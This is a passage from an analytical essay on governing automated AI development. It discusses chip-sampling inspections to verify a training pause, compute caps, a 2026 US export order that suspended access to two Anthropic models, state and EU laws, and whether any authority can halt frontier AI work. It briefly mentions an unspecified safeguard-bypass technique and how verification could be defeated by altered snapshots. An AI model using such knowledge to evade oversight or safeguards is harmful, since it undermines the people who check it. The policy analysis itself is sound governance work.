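If the run uses 1% of the chips, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95% chance of finding one the run is using. If it uses 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. This works only if they know where all the chips are and the developer can't alter the snapshots.

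Large data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites, but finding out what their computers are doing is harder. Shavit's design is best suited to detecting a single large training run. A pause on self-improvement would also have to cover the small experiments and coding agents that lead to better algorithms, and those are much harder to tell apart from ordinary business use.

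Limiting the compute that companies may use for AI research would deal with this more directly. Lifland prefers such caps to Amodei's proposal to block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. An inspector can count chips more objectively than judge an argument that a model is safe. But someone would still have to distinguish research from work for customers, because the same chips can do both.

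The ideas are fairly concrete, but nobody has a working system. According to Lifland and colleagues, July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signers presumably thought these tools did not exist yet.

### What governments can order

The US government has already shown that it can cut off access to a frontier model. On 12 June 2026, eight days after Anthropic published its essay, the government used its national security powers over exports to order the company to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*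 (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

For about two and a half weeks, the off button that Olson says is missing existed for two Anthropic products. The order restricted who could use finished models, which might have slowed research by taking tools away from some employees, but it did not ban training the next model. It also left Anthropic's competitors free to continue.

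The grounds for the order were also questionable. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, which the company understood to be about a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. After seeing a demonstration, Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any such workaround. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Still, an unexplained order is hard to contest and gives other developers little idea of what to avoid.

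AI-specific laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has passed a comparable law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028. All three states can fine companies that break the rules, but none of the laws creates an authority that can order a company to stop training a model.

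The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing the European market would be a serious penalty, but the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission could stop a company from using an unreleased model to build its successor. An American company could also accept the loss of European customers and continue its work.

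International appeals are not binding. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common risk limits. Neither the United States nor China signed it. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

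Amodei's legislative proposal would fill part of this gap within the United States. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei writes that the government should be able to block the commercial release, training or internal use of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined process for such decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers this to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own interests.

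Such a law would change more for a single company than for the whole field. At present, an operator can shut down its own systems if it notices the problem in time, so Olson's statement is too strong for a single system. It is about half right for a single company, which can stop its own programme but decides for itself whether to do so. Anthropic's policy, for example, does not require a halt at the point the company says it has now reached. Olson is right about all developers together, because no authority can order a halt in both the United States and China, and neither country has a proven way to check that the other has stopped.
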